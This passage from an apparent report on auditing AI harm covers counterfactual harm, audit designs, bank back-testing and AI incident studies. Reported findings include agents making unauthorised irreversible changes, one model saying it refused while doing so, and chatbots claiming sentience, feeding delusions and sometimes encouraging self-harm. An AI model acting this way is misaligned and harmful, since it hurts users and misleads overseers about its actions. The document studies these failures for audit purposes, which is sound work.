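Their main example is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. The system's standard allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence instead, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. If we hold fixed that the car never hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt had it not steered into the fence, so the manoeuvre harmed him. But if the car had done nothing, it would have hit the vehicle and injured him more, so they do not count this as "strict" harm. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that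 he would have avoided both crashes. If alerting him was an option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict depends on which alternatives the analyst includes, so an auditor shouldn't take the list from the manufacturer.

### Pre-emption, failure to benefit and overdetermination

In pre-emption, one event causes a loss just before another would have caused it. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so the basic counterfactual formula gives a harm of zero, which seems wrong. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing and conclude that Alice harmed Bob.

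Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict with a path-specific version of their formula, which leaves out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that nobody has given a principled way to choose the paths, so the analyst can tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that the paths are part of the question, as they are in ordinary studies of treatment effects. They compare two cases. In one, a thief takes one dollar from a victim before a better thief can take two. In the other, a shooter kills a captive painlessly to spare him death by torture. Intuitively, the thief harms the victim and the shooter does not harm the captive, but the cases have the same causal structure, so no fixed rule about paths would give both verdicts.

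Pre-emption could affect most of the wrongful refusals at the benefits office. Suppose staff would also have refused 1,200 of the 1,400 households. An analyst who uses the counterfactual formula with manual handling as the default would count 200 households as harmed. Under the causal account, the analyst can count all 1,400 by setting the default utility to that of being paid and holding fixed the fact that no member of staff refused them. The count of 200 seems right for deciding whether to keep the system, and the count of 1,400 for deciding whom to compensate.

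Simple comparisons confuse failing to benefit someone with harming them. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, he is worse off than if she had, but few people would say she harmed him. Her decision doesn't count as harm under either account if the default is suitably chosen, as either the action of giving nothing or the utility of having no clubs. If Bob had already paid for the clubs and Alice was the shop assistant, both defaults would change, and withholding the clubs would count as harm under both accounts. Eligible benefit claimants are more like the customer who has paid.

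Each team has a counterexample to the other's default. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the formula gives a result of no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that comparing the outcome with giving no treatment does show harm. Auditors need to be careful with defaults based on standard practice, because once an AI system has become the standard process, an operator could propose it as its own baseline. The system would then appear harmless however many people it wrongly refused.

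Richens and colleagues give an example that points in the opposite direction. Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity. Bob is back at his default utility, so by the causal account Alice didn't harm him. The account would count the theft as harm only if the analyst set the default above what Bob had to begin with. The same problem would arise if a charity rehoused the evicted families at no cost to them. Beckers and colleagues hold that reasonable people can disagree about defaults, and that a formal model at least shows where they disagree.

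Overdetermination occurs when two causes are present and either alone would have produced the loss. Suppose the office also buys a fraud detector from another company, both tools flag the same eligible household, and either flag is enough for a refusal. Removing one tool would not prevent the refusal, so the counterfactual formula gives each tool a harm of zero, even though the household lost 500 euros. Restricting the paths doesn't help, because neither flag affects the other. The causal account attributes the harm to the two flags jointly, but to neither alone, and gives no rule for dividing the 500 euros between the companies.

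The counterfactual formula could be defended by treating the office's decision to run both tools as the relevant action. If the default is to run neither tool, and staff would then have paid the household, the formula gives a harm of the full 500 euros. That works for an audit of the office but not for an audit of either supplier. An auditor should therefore report the loss once, as joint harm, and leave its division to a court or a contract.

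### What data can identify

No auditor can observe what would have happened to a household under the process it did not go through. Even a perfect randomised comparison gives only the rate of harm under each process. Let *p*1 be the rate of wrongful refusal with the system and *p*0 the rate with manual handling. The share of applicants whom the system refused but staff would have paid then lies between these limits:

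max(0, *p*1 − *p*0) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*1, 1 − *p*0)

With rates of 1.4% and 1.2%, the share is between 0.2% and 1.4%, or 200 to 1,400 households. It is lowest if the two sets of refusals overlap as much as possible, and highest if they don't overlap at all.

| Applicants wrongly refused | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Under both processes | 1,200 | 0 |
| Only by the system | 200 | 1,400 |
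| Only by staff | 0 | 1,200 |
| Under neither | 98,600 | 97,400 |

Because both columns produce the same refusal rates, a larger trial would estimate those rates more precisely but would not narrow these limits. The limits for evictions are closer together, at 200 and 300, because manual handling led to so few evictions. If no household suffers both a refusal and an eviction under either process, the gross harm from the system is at least 900,000 euros, which equals the net rise, and at most 1.9 million euros.

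Information about applicants can narrow the range. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) calculate the limits separately for people with the same characteristics and then average them, which never gives a wider range. Suppose 1,000 eligible applicants have a document missing, and each process wrongly refuses 900 of them. Staff would have paid only 100 of them, so the system can have refused at most 100 people in this group whom staff would have paid. The system's other 500 refusals could all be people staff would have paid, so the upper limit falls from 1,400 to 600. Other characteristics can raise the lower limit by showing that the two processes refuse different kinds of applicant.

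Auditors can narrow the range further, to exactly 200 households harmed, by assuming that the system never pays an eligible household that staff would have refused. Statisticians call this kind of assumption monotonicity, because it means that switching processes changes outcomes in only one direction. It is hard to defend at the benefits office, where staff and software may make quite different mistakes.

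Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, study a setting where such an assumption is more plausible. Their systems require an expert to choose from a shortlist of possible answers. They assume that an expert who finds the right answer on a longer list would also find it on any shorter list that includes it. Under this assumption, a shortlist does harm only when it omits the right answer and the expert would have been right alone, so an auditor can estimate the harm rate before deployment from the expert's unaided work. But nobody can test the assumption, because it compares the same expert on the same case under two conditions.

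They also offer a weaker, testable assumption, that shorter lists containing the right answer do not lower experts' success rate. This assumption gives only bounds on the harm rate. Suppose that, in 100 cases, an expert working alone is right in 5 where the list omits the right answer and wrong in 15 where the list includes it. The harm rate is 5% under the stronger assumption and between 5% and 20% under the weaker one.

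### Harm by different routes

A total can hide one route to harm if the system also does good in another way. Yan and colleagues separate harm that passes through a measured intermediate step from harm that does not. At the benefits office the step could be waiting time. Let *Y*(*s*, *w*) be how well off a household is under process *s* (1 for the system, 0 for manual handling) with waiting time *w*, and let *W*(*s*) be its waiting time under process *s*. A household suffers:

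- direct harm if *Y*(1, *W*(0)) < *Y*(0, *W*(0));
- indirect harm if *Y*(1, *W*(1)) < *Y*(1, *W*(0));
- total harm if *Y*(1, *W*(1)) < *Y*(0, *W*(0)).

The direct comparison changes the process but keeps the waiting time the household would have had under manual handling. The indirect comparison keeps the system and changes only the waiting time.

The shares of people harmed by the direct and indirect routes do not add up to the share harmed overall. Yan and colleagues construct a population in which the direct route harms half the people and the indirect route exactly cancels that harm. For the other half, the indirect route does the harm and the direct route cancels it. Each route harms 50% of people, but nobody is worse off overall. In a more realistic simulation, the average effect was positive, but 22% of people were worse off overall. The direct route harmed 41% and the indirect route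 22%.

They also reanalysed Moving to Opportunity, a randomised experiment that offered low-income American families vouchers to move to neighbourhoods with less poverty. Earlier studies had found that relocation improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer harmed the mental health of at least 27% of participants through routes other than neighbourhood poverty. Those participants may not have been worse off overall, since living among less poverty may have offset the harm. The limits for harm through neighbourhood poverty were too wide to be informative.

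The method makes the strong assumption that the recorded characteristics account for everything that affects both neighbourhood poverty and mental health. It needs this assumption because researchers randomised the vouchers but not the poverty of the neighbourhoods where people ended up. The method also compares states that no experiment can produce for the same person, such as the system's decision combined with the waiting time from manual handling. An auditor can use it to find a route worth examining, but should be cautious about quoting its percentages as a finding of harm.

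### Designs open to an auditor

To use any of these limits, an auditor needs credible baseline rates. The cleanest source is a holdout group, a random sample of applications that staff continue to handle manually. Randomisation makes the holdout group and the remaining applications alike on average, but the comparison also assumes that how one application is handled does not affect another. That assumption could easily fail at the benefits office. If the system sends thousands of cases to the staff who also handle the holdout group, the queue delays both groups and the comparison understates the harm.

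Holdouts also have to be large when harm is rare. With 5% of applications in the holdout, the margin of error on the difference in refusal rates would be about 0.3 percentage points, more than the actual difference of 0.2. The same holdout would usually detect the rise in evictions, because it would contain about 5 evictions, compared with the 15 expected at the system's rate.

Operators that refuse to keep two processes running for long may still be willing to introduce the system at different offices in different months. An auditor can then compare offices that have switched with those that have not yet switched. If the order is random, the comparison is close to an experiment. Otherwise the auditor must assume that harm would have followed the same trend at both sets of offices without the system, which is doubtful if managers started with the offices that had the worst backlogs. Staggered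 rollout also avoids the shared queue, as long as each office has its own staff.

A threshold lets auditors compare similar applicants after the fact. If the office sends everyone with a score above 70 to a manual check, applicants who score 71 should closely resemble those who score 69. A jump in evictions at the cut-off is evidence that the check caused the increase. This assumes that nothing else changes at 70 and that neither applicants nor staff can manipulate scores to cross the cut-off. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, and it measures the effect of the check rather than of the whole system.

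A before-and-after comparison needs the least cooperation but relies on the strongest assumption, that nothing else changed. If rents rose in the year of the launch, evictions would increase under any process. Auditors usually correct for this by subtracting the change at similar offices that kept manual handling. If evictions there rose by 50 per 100,000 applications, the auditor would attribute 150 additional evictions to the system instead of 200. This still assumes that all the offices would have followed the same trend without the system.

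An external auditor can often apply the last two designs to existing records, but holdouts and staggered rollouts require the operator to plan ahead. A regulator that wants good evidence of harm should therefore ask for a holdout or a random rollout order before launch.

### Harm in a new setting

These designs measure harm where a system already operates, but an auditor may also have to judge a system that is about to move to another city or group of users. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far past behaviour can support such a judgement. They consider an AI agent that chooses the action with the highest expected score under its internal model of the world. They assume that the observer has full data on the agent's decisions and their results in one setting, and that the agent's model predicts those results correctly.

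In one example, a medical agent chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that blood pressure also affects. It then has to treat patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit all the earlier data equally well. Under one, A works for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. Under the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. More data from the original setting wouldn't show which model the agent has, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

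How far past behaviour narrows down later decisions depends on what the observer knows about the change. When the observer can specify exactly which variable will change and to what value, past behaviour sometimes rules out certain decisions. Data from several settings, or about the new population, can narrow the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no decision if the observer knows only that something affecting a variable will change.

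The harm an agent does depends on its decisions, so past behaviour alone can at best put bounds on the harm it would do in a new setting. The paper's own theorem about harm is narrower. It shows that behaviour puts bounds on, but does not determine, the harm that a decision would cause in the setting already observed, according to the agent's internal model.

The scoring component at the benefits office is easier to predict than such an agent, provided the auditor has access to it. The auditor can run it on applications from a second city and see which ones it scores as high-risk. The auditor would still have to find out in that city how long landlords wait for late rent.

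## Checking forecasts of harm against what happened

After a system has run in a new city for a year, an auditor can compare the developer's recorded forecast with the actual outcomes instead of inferring what the system would do there. Banks call this back-testing.

The auditor first takes a dated copy of the forecast that nobody can revise, then defines the event to be counted, for example the refusal of payment to a household that met every condition for it. The auditor then collects outcomes for all cases or for a random sample, and tests whether the difference between forecast and outcome is larger than chance would produce. Like the harm functional, the definition has to be set before the outcomes are known. Otherwise, a developer who saw a high count could argue for excluding refusals that were later reversed on appeal.

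An auditor needs to know how errors cluster before concluding that a forecast was wrong. The developer of the benefits system forecast 1,000 wrongful refusals in 100,000 applications, and the actual count was 1,400. If errors are independent, the yearly count should vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 31. The excess would then be nearly 13 standard deviations, which chance can't explain. But errors often come in batches. If each misread form led to 50 wrongful refusals, the standard deviation would be about 220, and the same excess would be less than two standard deviations.

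### Counting a bank's bad days

A bank's trading model forecasts each day's value at risk. At the 99% level, this is a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, defines an exception in its *Internal models approach* as a day on which the loss is greater than the forecast. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

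If the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*), where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of no exceptions and a 10.8% chance of five or more, so a supervisor who rejected every model with five or more would reject about one accurate model in nine. A higher cut-off rejects fewer accurate models but accepts more inaccurate ones. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities of both errors. In the table, a "97% model" is one whose limit holds on only 97% of days, so on average it has three times as many exceptions as it should.

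| Exceptions needed to reject | Accurate model rejected | 98% model accepted | 97% model accepted | 95% model accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

No single cut-off makes both kinds of error rare, so the Basel Committee uses three zones. A model with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, which has no consequences for the bank. A model with five to nine is in the amber zone and may or may not be accurate. The bank can present further evidence, but its capital requirement rises with each exception. A model with ten or more is in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use it. The multiplier used to set the capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and is 2.00 in the red zone.

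An auditor who checked 250 benefit applications against the forecast rate of 1% could use the same zones. At the actual rate of 1.4%, the sample would contain 3.5 wrongful refusals on average and would fall in the green zone about 73% of the time. A green result from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the forecast was right.

The count also doesn't measure how far each loss exceeds the limit, so an auditor interested in the amount of harm has to back-test the amounts lost in euros as well as the number of losses over the limit.

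Some of the supporting rules would improve AI audits. If a bank cannot produce either the day's result or the day's forecast, that day counts as an exception, so poor records never make a model look better. The bank must also document and explain every exception, and calculate its results in two ways. Actual profit and loss includes trades made during the day, while hypothetical profit and loss revalues the previous evening's holdings at the new prices. The hypothetical figure tests the model alone, and the actual one can reveal risks from how the bank uses it. Similarly, an auditor at the benefits office could check both the component's recommendations on a fixed set of applications and the decisions households received after staff intervened.

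### Losses that the bank's model leaves out

The most useful feature of bank back-testing is that profit and loss includes trading losses from every cause, even those the bank's model omits. A loss from an omitted cause can therefore produce an exception, although the exception doesn't identify the cause.

The Basel Committee has a second test for missing causes. For each trading desk, the bank compares the daily results from its risk model with hypothetical profit and loss from its full pricing systems. Over 250 days, the two series must have a rank correlation above 0.80, and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions must be below 0.09. If the correlation is under 0.70 or the gap is over 0.12, the desk must calculate its capital with a standard formula instead of its own model.

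At the benefits office, such a test would compare each household's total loss with its loss from the causes in the forecast. Wrongful refusals account for only 37% of the total, so an auditor would see that the forecast had missed a large source of loss, even without having thought of evictions. But no benefits office records everything its applicants lose.

Some of a model's omissions are known in advance. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, covers these in a framework called "risks not in VaR", where VaR is value at risk. Banks must hold capital against all risks that their models miss or capture badly, including one-off events. They must identify and measure these risks at least quarterly, and the PRA can add to the list. The framework's scope is the same in the PRA's *Market risk* (2026), which applies during 2027, as in its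 *Market risk* (2020).

A bank calculates a separate value at risk for each missing factor if it has enough data. Otherwise, it runs a stress test and counts at least the resulting loss. Banks may not offset one missing risk against another. In its successor version of *Market risk* (2026), which takes effect in 2028, the PRA renames the framework "risks not in models" and asks each bank for a single inventory of the limitations and assumptions that could affect its results.

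The list also affects which exceptions count in the back-test. Under the PRA's rules, a supervisor may disregard an exception if it arose from a risk that the model omits and that the bank already holds capital against. The Basel Committee has a similar exemption. In its example, a desk with a value at risk of 1 million euros loses 1.5 million. Capital of 0.8 million for the missing risk would cover the excess, but the exception still counts because the capital has to exceed the whole loss.

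AI developers could adopt most of this. Suppose the benefits developer had listed late payment as a risk outside its forecast and run a stress test with 500 evictions, at a cost of 2 million euros. The 300 evictions that followed would have been within a published allowance. Mentioning possible delays in the documentation without giving an amount would not have earned the exemption. The ban on offsetting would also stop a developer from using an overestimate of refusals to hide an underestimate of evictions.

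The incentives are harder to transfer to AI. A bank bears its own trading losses and holds capital to absorb them, while applicants bear the losses at a benefits office. A developer that leaves a risk off its list saves work and may never suffer the resulting harm. A power like the PRA's to add risks to the list would therefore matter even more for AI.

### A health-risk score with the wrong target

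Many US health systems use an algorithm to help choose which patients with complex needs receive extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan, examined one such algorithm. Patients whose risk scores reached the 97th percentile automatically became candidates for the extra care. Those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could become candidates depending on their doctors' input.

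The algorithm used future health-care costs as a proxy for health needs, and it was well calibrated for costs. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. A back-test of costs by race would therefore have found little wrong.

The researchers compared the scores with health instead. Their main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients received less treatment for the same level of illness, so they cost less and received lower scores than equally sick white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm automatically selected, and the researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% without the bias.

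The error was in the choice of target, so more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed it. To find it, the researchers needed each patient's score from the algorithm and the number of chronic conditions that patient had, which the algorithm did not use as its target. According to HealthExec, a trade publication, their data included the algorithm's inputs and outputs as well as the outcomes, which outside researchers rarely have for a commercial product.

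The manufacturer repeated the analysis on more than 3.5 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. These results only cover who was selected for help, so an auditor who wanted to measure the harm would also have to estimate how much illness the extra care would have prevented.

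### A sepsis model outside its developer's data

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations.

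Their main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's result was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, at an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. These figures imply that only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

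Unlike the health-cost algorithm, this model was designed to predict the right condition, but it performed worse at a hospital outside the developer's data. The hospital's own scores and clinical records revealed the drop. The contrast between the two cases is imperfect because Epic had also defined sepsis differently from the Michigan researchers. One of those researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from the difference in definitions.

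External studies of the first version at other hospitals found areas under the curve from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A good result at one hospital therefore did not reliably predict a good result at another.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals adjust using their own past data. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on a standard clinical definition of sepsis, so Epic changed both the target and the training data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65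 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's internal figures for the new version had been 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's estimate broadly matched the external results.

False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To find one case that would begin in the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

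The bank rule on missing forecasts would change one of these results. Without a blood count, the new version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If an auditor counted them all as missed, the model's detection rate there would fall from 60% to about 42%. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of how well the scores work, but the system did not help patients who had sepsis and no score.

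### Failures too rare for the test set

Hospitals can back-test a sepsis model within months because sepsis is common. A chatbot's worst failures may be so rare that no test of practical size contains one. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in 100,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but if people hold ten million conversations a day, the model will fail about 100 times daily. Finding no failures in 1,000 conversations shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which at that volume would allow up to 30,000 failures a day.

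*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from the probability that each test query will elicit the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sometimes measure this even if they never see the behaviour, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of each piece of a given harmful answer gives the chance that the model will produce that answer. Testers can then identify a query that would elicit the behaviour once in a million attempts without running it a million times.

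The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a flood wall must be. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution has one of a few mathematical shapes. An analyst can fit one of these shapes to the worst queries in a test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the worst fails once in 100,000 attempts, the tenth-worst once in a million and the hundredth-worst once in ten million. Each tenfold step toward the worst query raises the failure rate tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 queries would fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the worst of ten million would fail once in ten. The worst of 100 million would fail every time, so the failure rate must start rising more slowly somewhere before that point, but the test data don't show where.

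A related formula gives the chance that *n* queries include at least one dangerous query, meaning one whose failure probability is above some limit. If a share *s* of all queries are dangerous, that chance is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. If *s* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 queries and over 99% for 50,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested a forecast of this type on 7,725 queries (309 originals with 25 paraphrases each). Estimates from 30% of the queries closely predicted the risk in the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because the second group was only a little over twice the size of the first and came from the same collection. Real use may involve thousands of times as many queries from people who behave differently.

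The main weakness of this approach is the difference between test queries and real ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, in the hope that earlier queries resemble later ones. It also suggests updating forecasts during deployment, when real queries are available. The main alternative is to search for queries that make the model fail. But a search can find failures so rare that no user would ever trigger them, and it can miss common ones if it doesn't cover the kinds of queries that cause them. Both methods need someone to name the behaviour first, so neither can forecast a kind of harm that nobody has listed.

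A developer could check such a forecast by publishing it before release and then measuring the failure rate in real conversations. Suppose the developer forecasts ten failures per million conversations and grades a random sample of one million. If the forecast is accurate, the sample would contain 16 or more failures only about 5% of the time, so 16 is a reasonable alarm level. If the true rate were double the forecast, the count would still fall below that level about 16% of the time.

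A million conversations are too many for people to read, so another AI system would have to grade them, and its mistakes could outnumber the real failures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, it would add about 100 false failures to the ten real ones. The developer would need people to review everything the grader flagged, plus a sample of what it passed.

### Agents that pass on one run and fail on the next

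An AI agent, which acts on other software as well as producing text, can complete a task safely on one run and do damage on the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often a single test run would miss such damage. The study ran nine models through 20 tasks in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems, usually 8 or 16 times per task, for 2,128 runs in total. Each run began with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with its starting state and recorded damage if the agent had made an irreversible change outside its task. One task required the agent to wait for a committee's approval before making a change.

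No model did damage on every run of any task. If damage occurs with probability *p* on each run, an audit of *k* runs misses it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Across the 13 model-task combinations that caused damage in the development phase, a single run would have missed the damage 80% of the time on average. For three models that Khurdi held out for a later test, the average was 57.5%, but Khurdi treats this result as descriptive because it comes from five combinations, fewer than the eight required in advance. The most capable model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run would miss that damage 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

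These miss rates apply to one model on one task. An auditor who ran all 20 tasks once would have more chances to catch damage. The weakest model did damage on seven tasks, and at the average miss rate, running each task once would miss the damage on all seven only about 21% of the time. Single-run audits are therefore least informative about the most capable models, because those models do damage on few tasks.

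The averages probably understate the true miss rate, because a combination that rarely causes damage could easily cause none in all 8 runs and be left out of the calculation. Khurdi designed the tasks to make damage fairly frequent and calibrated them using the development models, so the study provides little evidence about how often agents do damage in ordinary work. Its results also come from a single simulated environment.

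The paper's method of detecting damage may be more useful to auditors than its percentages. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B said it was refusing to make the unapproved change but made it anyway. Anyone who judged those runs by the transcript would have recorded safe refusals. The simulated environment's checks looked at only two fields on that task and scored 18 of 20 damaging runs by the later models as successes. Like a bank's profit and loss, a comparison of the whole database shows the actual result, so it reveals any unauthorised change, including those nobody had thought to check for. It can't reveal harm outside the database, such as what happened to a customer whose case the agent sent to the wrong team.

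### Outcomes that nobody recorded

A back-test can also go wrong because of how people record outcomes. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If both the model and the staff missed a case, and the patient was never treated, the study didn't count it as a miss. Alerts could also create the outcomes they predicted, by prompting staff to order the cultures and antibiotics that counted as sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed similar after the new version arrived, and all four health systems had already been using alerts from the old version. This suggests that the switch did little to change who counted as a case, but the count still leaves out any patients with sepsis whom nobody treated.

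Incomplete records could reverse the result at the benefits office. Suppose the office learns of wrongful refusals only from successful appeals, and half of the 1,400 wrongly refused households appeal and win. The office would record 700 wrongful refusals against a forecast of 1,000 and conclude that the developer had overestimated the number. An auditor could avoid this error by having caseworkers re-examine a random sample of refusals, whether or not the household appealed.

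Back-testing measures misestimated harm well when records are good, because the forecast specifies the event the auditor should count. There is no such forecast for the evictions, but omitting them implies that there will be none, so a single eviction caused by a delayed payment is enough to prove the forecast wrong. Finding out that the eviction happened is harder, because no one has the data and the auditor must match the office's list of applicants to the housing court's files.

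## Finding kinds of harm that nobody listed

An auditor has no reason to ask the housing court for its files until someone suggests that late payments lead to evictions. This harm is missing from the developer's forecast, and few tools help auditors look elsewhere. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) sorted 390 AI auditing tools by the stage of auditing work they support. Only 45 of them (12%) were for discovering harms, and these included hotlines, bug bounties and incident databases. The collection consists mostly of English-language tools from Western organisations and ends in September 2023, so the share may have changed since.

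### Asking the people affected

The simplest method is to read complaints in full. Suppose the complaint form at the benefits office has one box for wrong decisions and one for slow ones. A household evicted while waiting for a decision would tick "slow", and a count of ticks would not distinguish its case from any other delay. The eviction would appear only in the household's own words. An auditor can get the full complaints from the operator's file, or from advice centres and support groups without the operator's help. Neither source covers people who never complained, for example because they didn't know that software had scored their application.

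*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of mental harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, had collected through a web form. Clinicians working in pairs found descriptions consistent with delusions in 55% of the accounts, social isolation in 57%, relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. A test that grades a chatbot's answers can't detect that a user has lost a job. The form for people writing about someone else offered 13 types of harm to tick, an "other" box and open questions. Any harm that the support group hadn't thought of could appear only under "other" or in the open answers.

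Of the 185 accounts, 95 came from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Relatives and others described a loss of insight in 60% of cases, compared with 22% among people writing about themselves. Someone in the middle of a delusion is unlikely to report it as one, though people may also be more likely to write in about a relative whose case is severe. Four of the accounts by relatives and others described a suicide, while 12 of the 13 accounts about people under 18 came from the young people themselves. An auditor who relied on one kind of witness would miss either the suicides or nearly all the minors. Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts as early warning signals and draw no conclusion about how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

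Interviews can establish the order of events, such as how long the rent went unpaid before the landlord acted. Interviews require contact details, and evicted households are among the hardest to reach because the office has their old address. Shelters and tenants' groups can help find them. Spokespeople are a weaker substitute for the households themselves. According to *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, choosing a few people to represent a community can hide disagreements within it.

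A bounty program pays outsiders who demonstrate a flaw. Testers need a running system and a promise that the company will not sue or ban them. Bounties suit failures that one person can reproduce on demand, such as an answer that contains dangerous instructions. They do not suit harms such as eviction, which nobody can reproduce on demand, and people who are waiting for benefits rarely have the time or skill to test software. If a program pays only for listed types of flaw, testers also have little reason to look for others.

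### Donated conversations

Chatbot users can export their conversations and give them to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their ChatGPT histories under the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. An auditor using this method needs the users' consent but not the company's. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded new and occasional users.

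For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages. The researchers read samples and wrote 53 codes for what they saw, drawing also on clinical questionnaires about psychosis. They later reduced the codes to 28. A language model then applied the codes to every message. The model can find only what the codes describe, so researchers have to discover unlisted kinds of harm during the reading.

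One participant first used a chatbot to write fiction, then came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. A forecast that listed delusions could still miss this route to them. Across all the logs, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages presented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred them to help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%.

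On a test set of 560 messages, the model's labels matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Agreement was much lower for some codes, and close to chance for false claims about the chatbot's own abilities. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 17% and 33%, and an auditor shouldn't rely on either without seeing the data. These percentages don't estimate how common the harm is among all users, because the researchers included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion. Some participants joined through the Human Line Project, so they may also have written some of the 185 accounts.

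Recruiting ordinary users gives auditors a more meaningful denominator for a rate of harm. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their full ChatGPT histories, and identified 15,555 conversations about health. A language model rated about one in five of these high-risk. In every country, most users had received at least one high-risk answer. All the participants came from one crowdsourcing platform, and the logs seldom show what users did with the advice.

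### Clustering conversations without reading them

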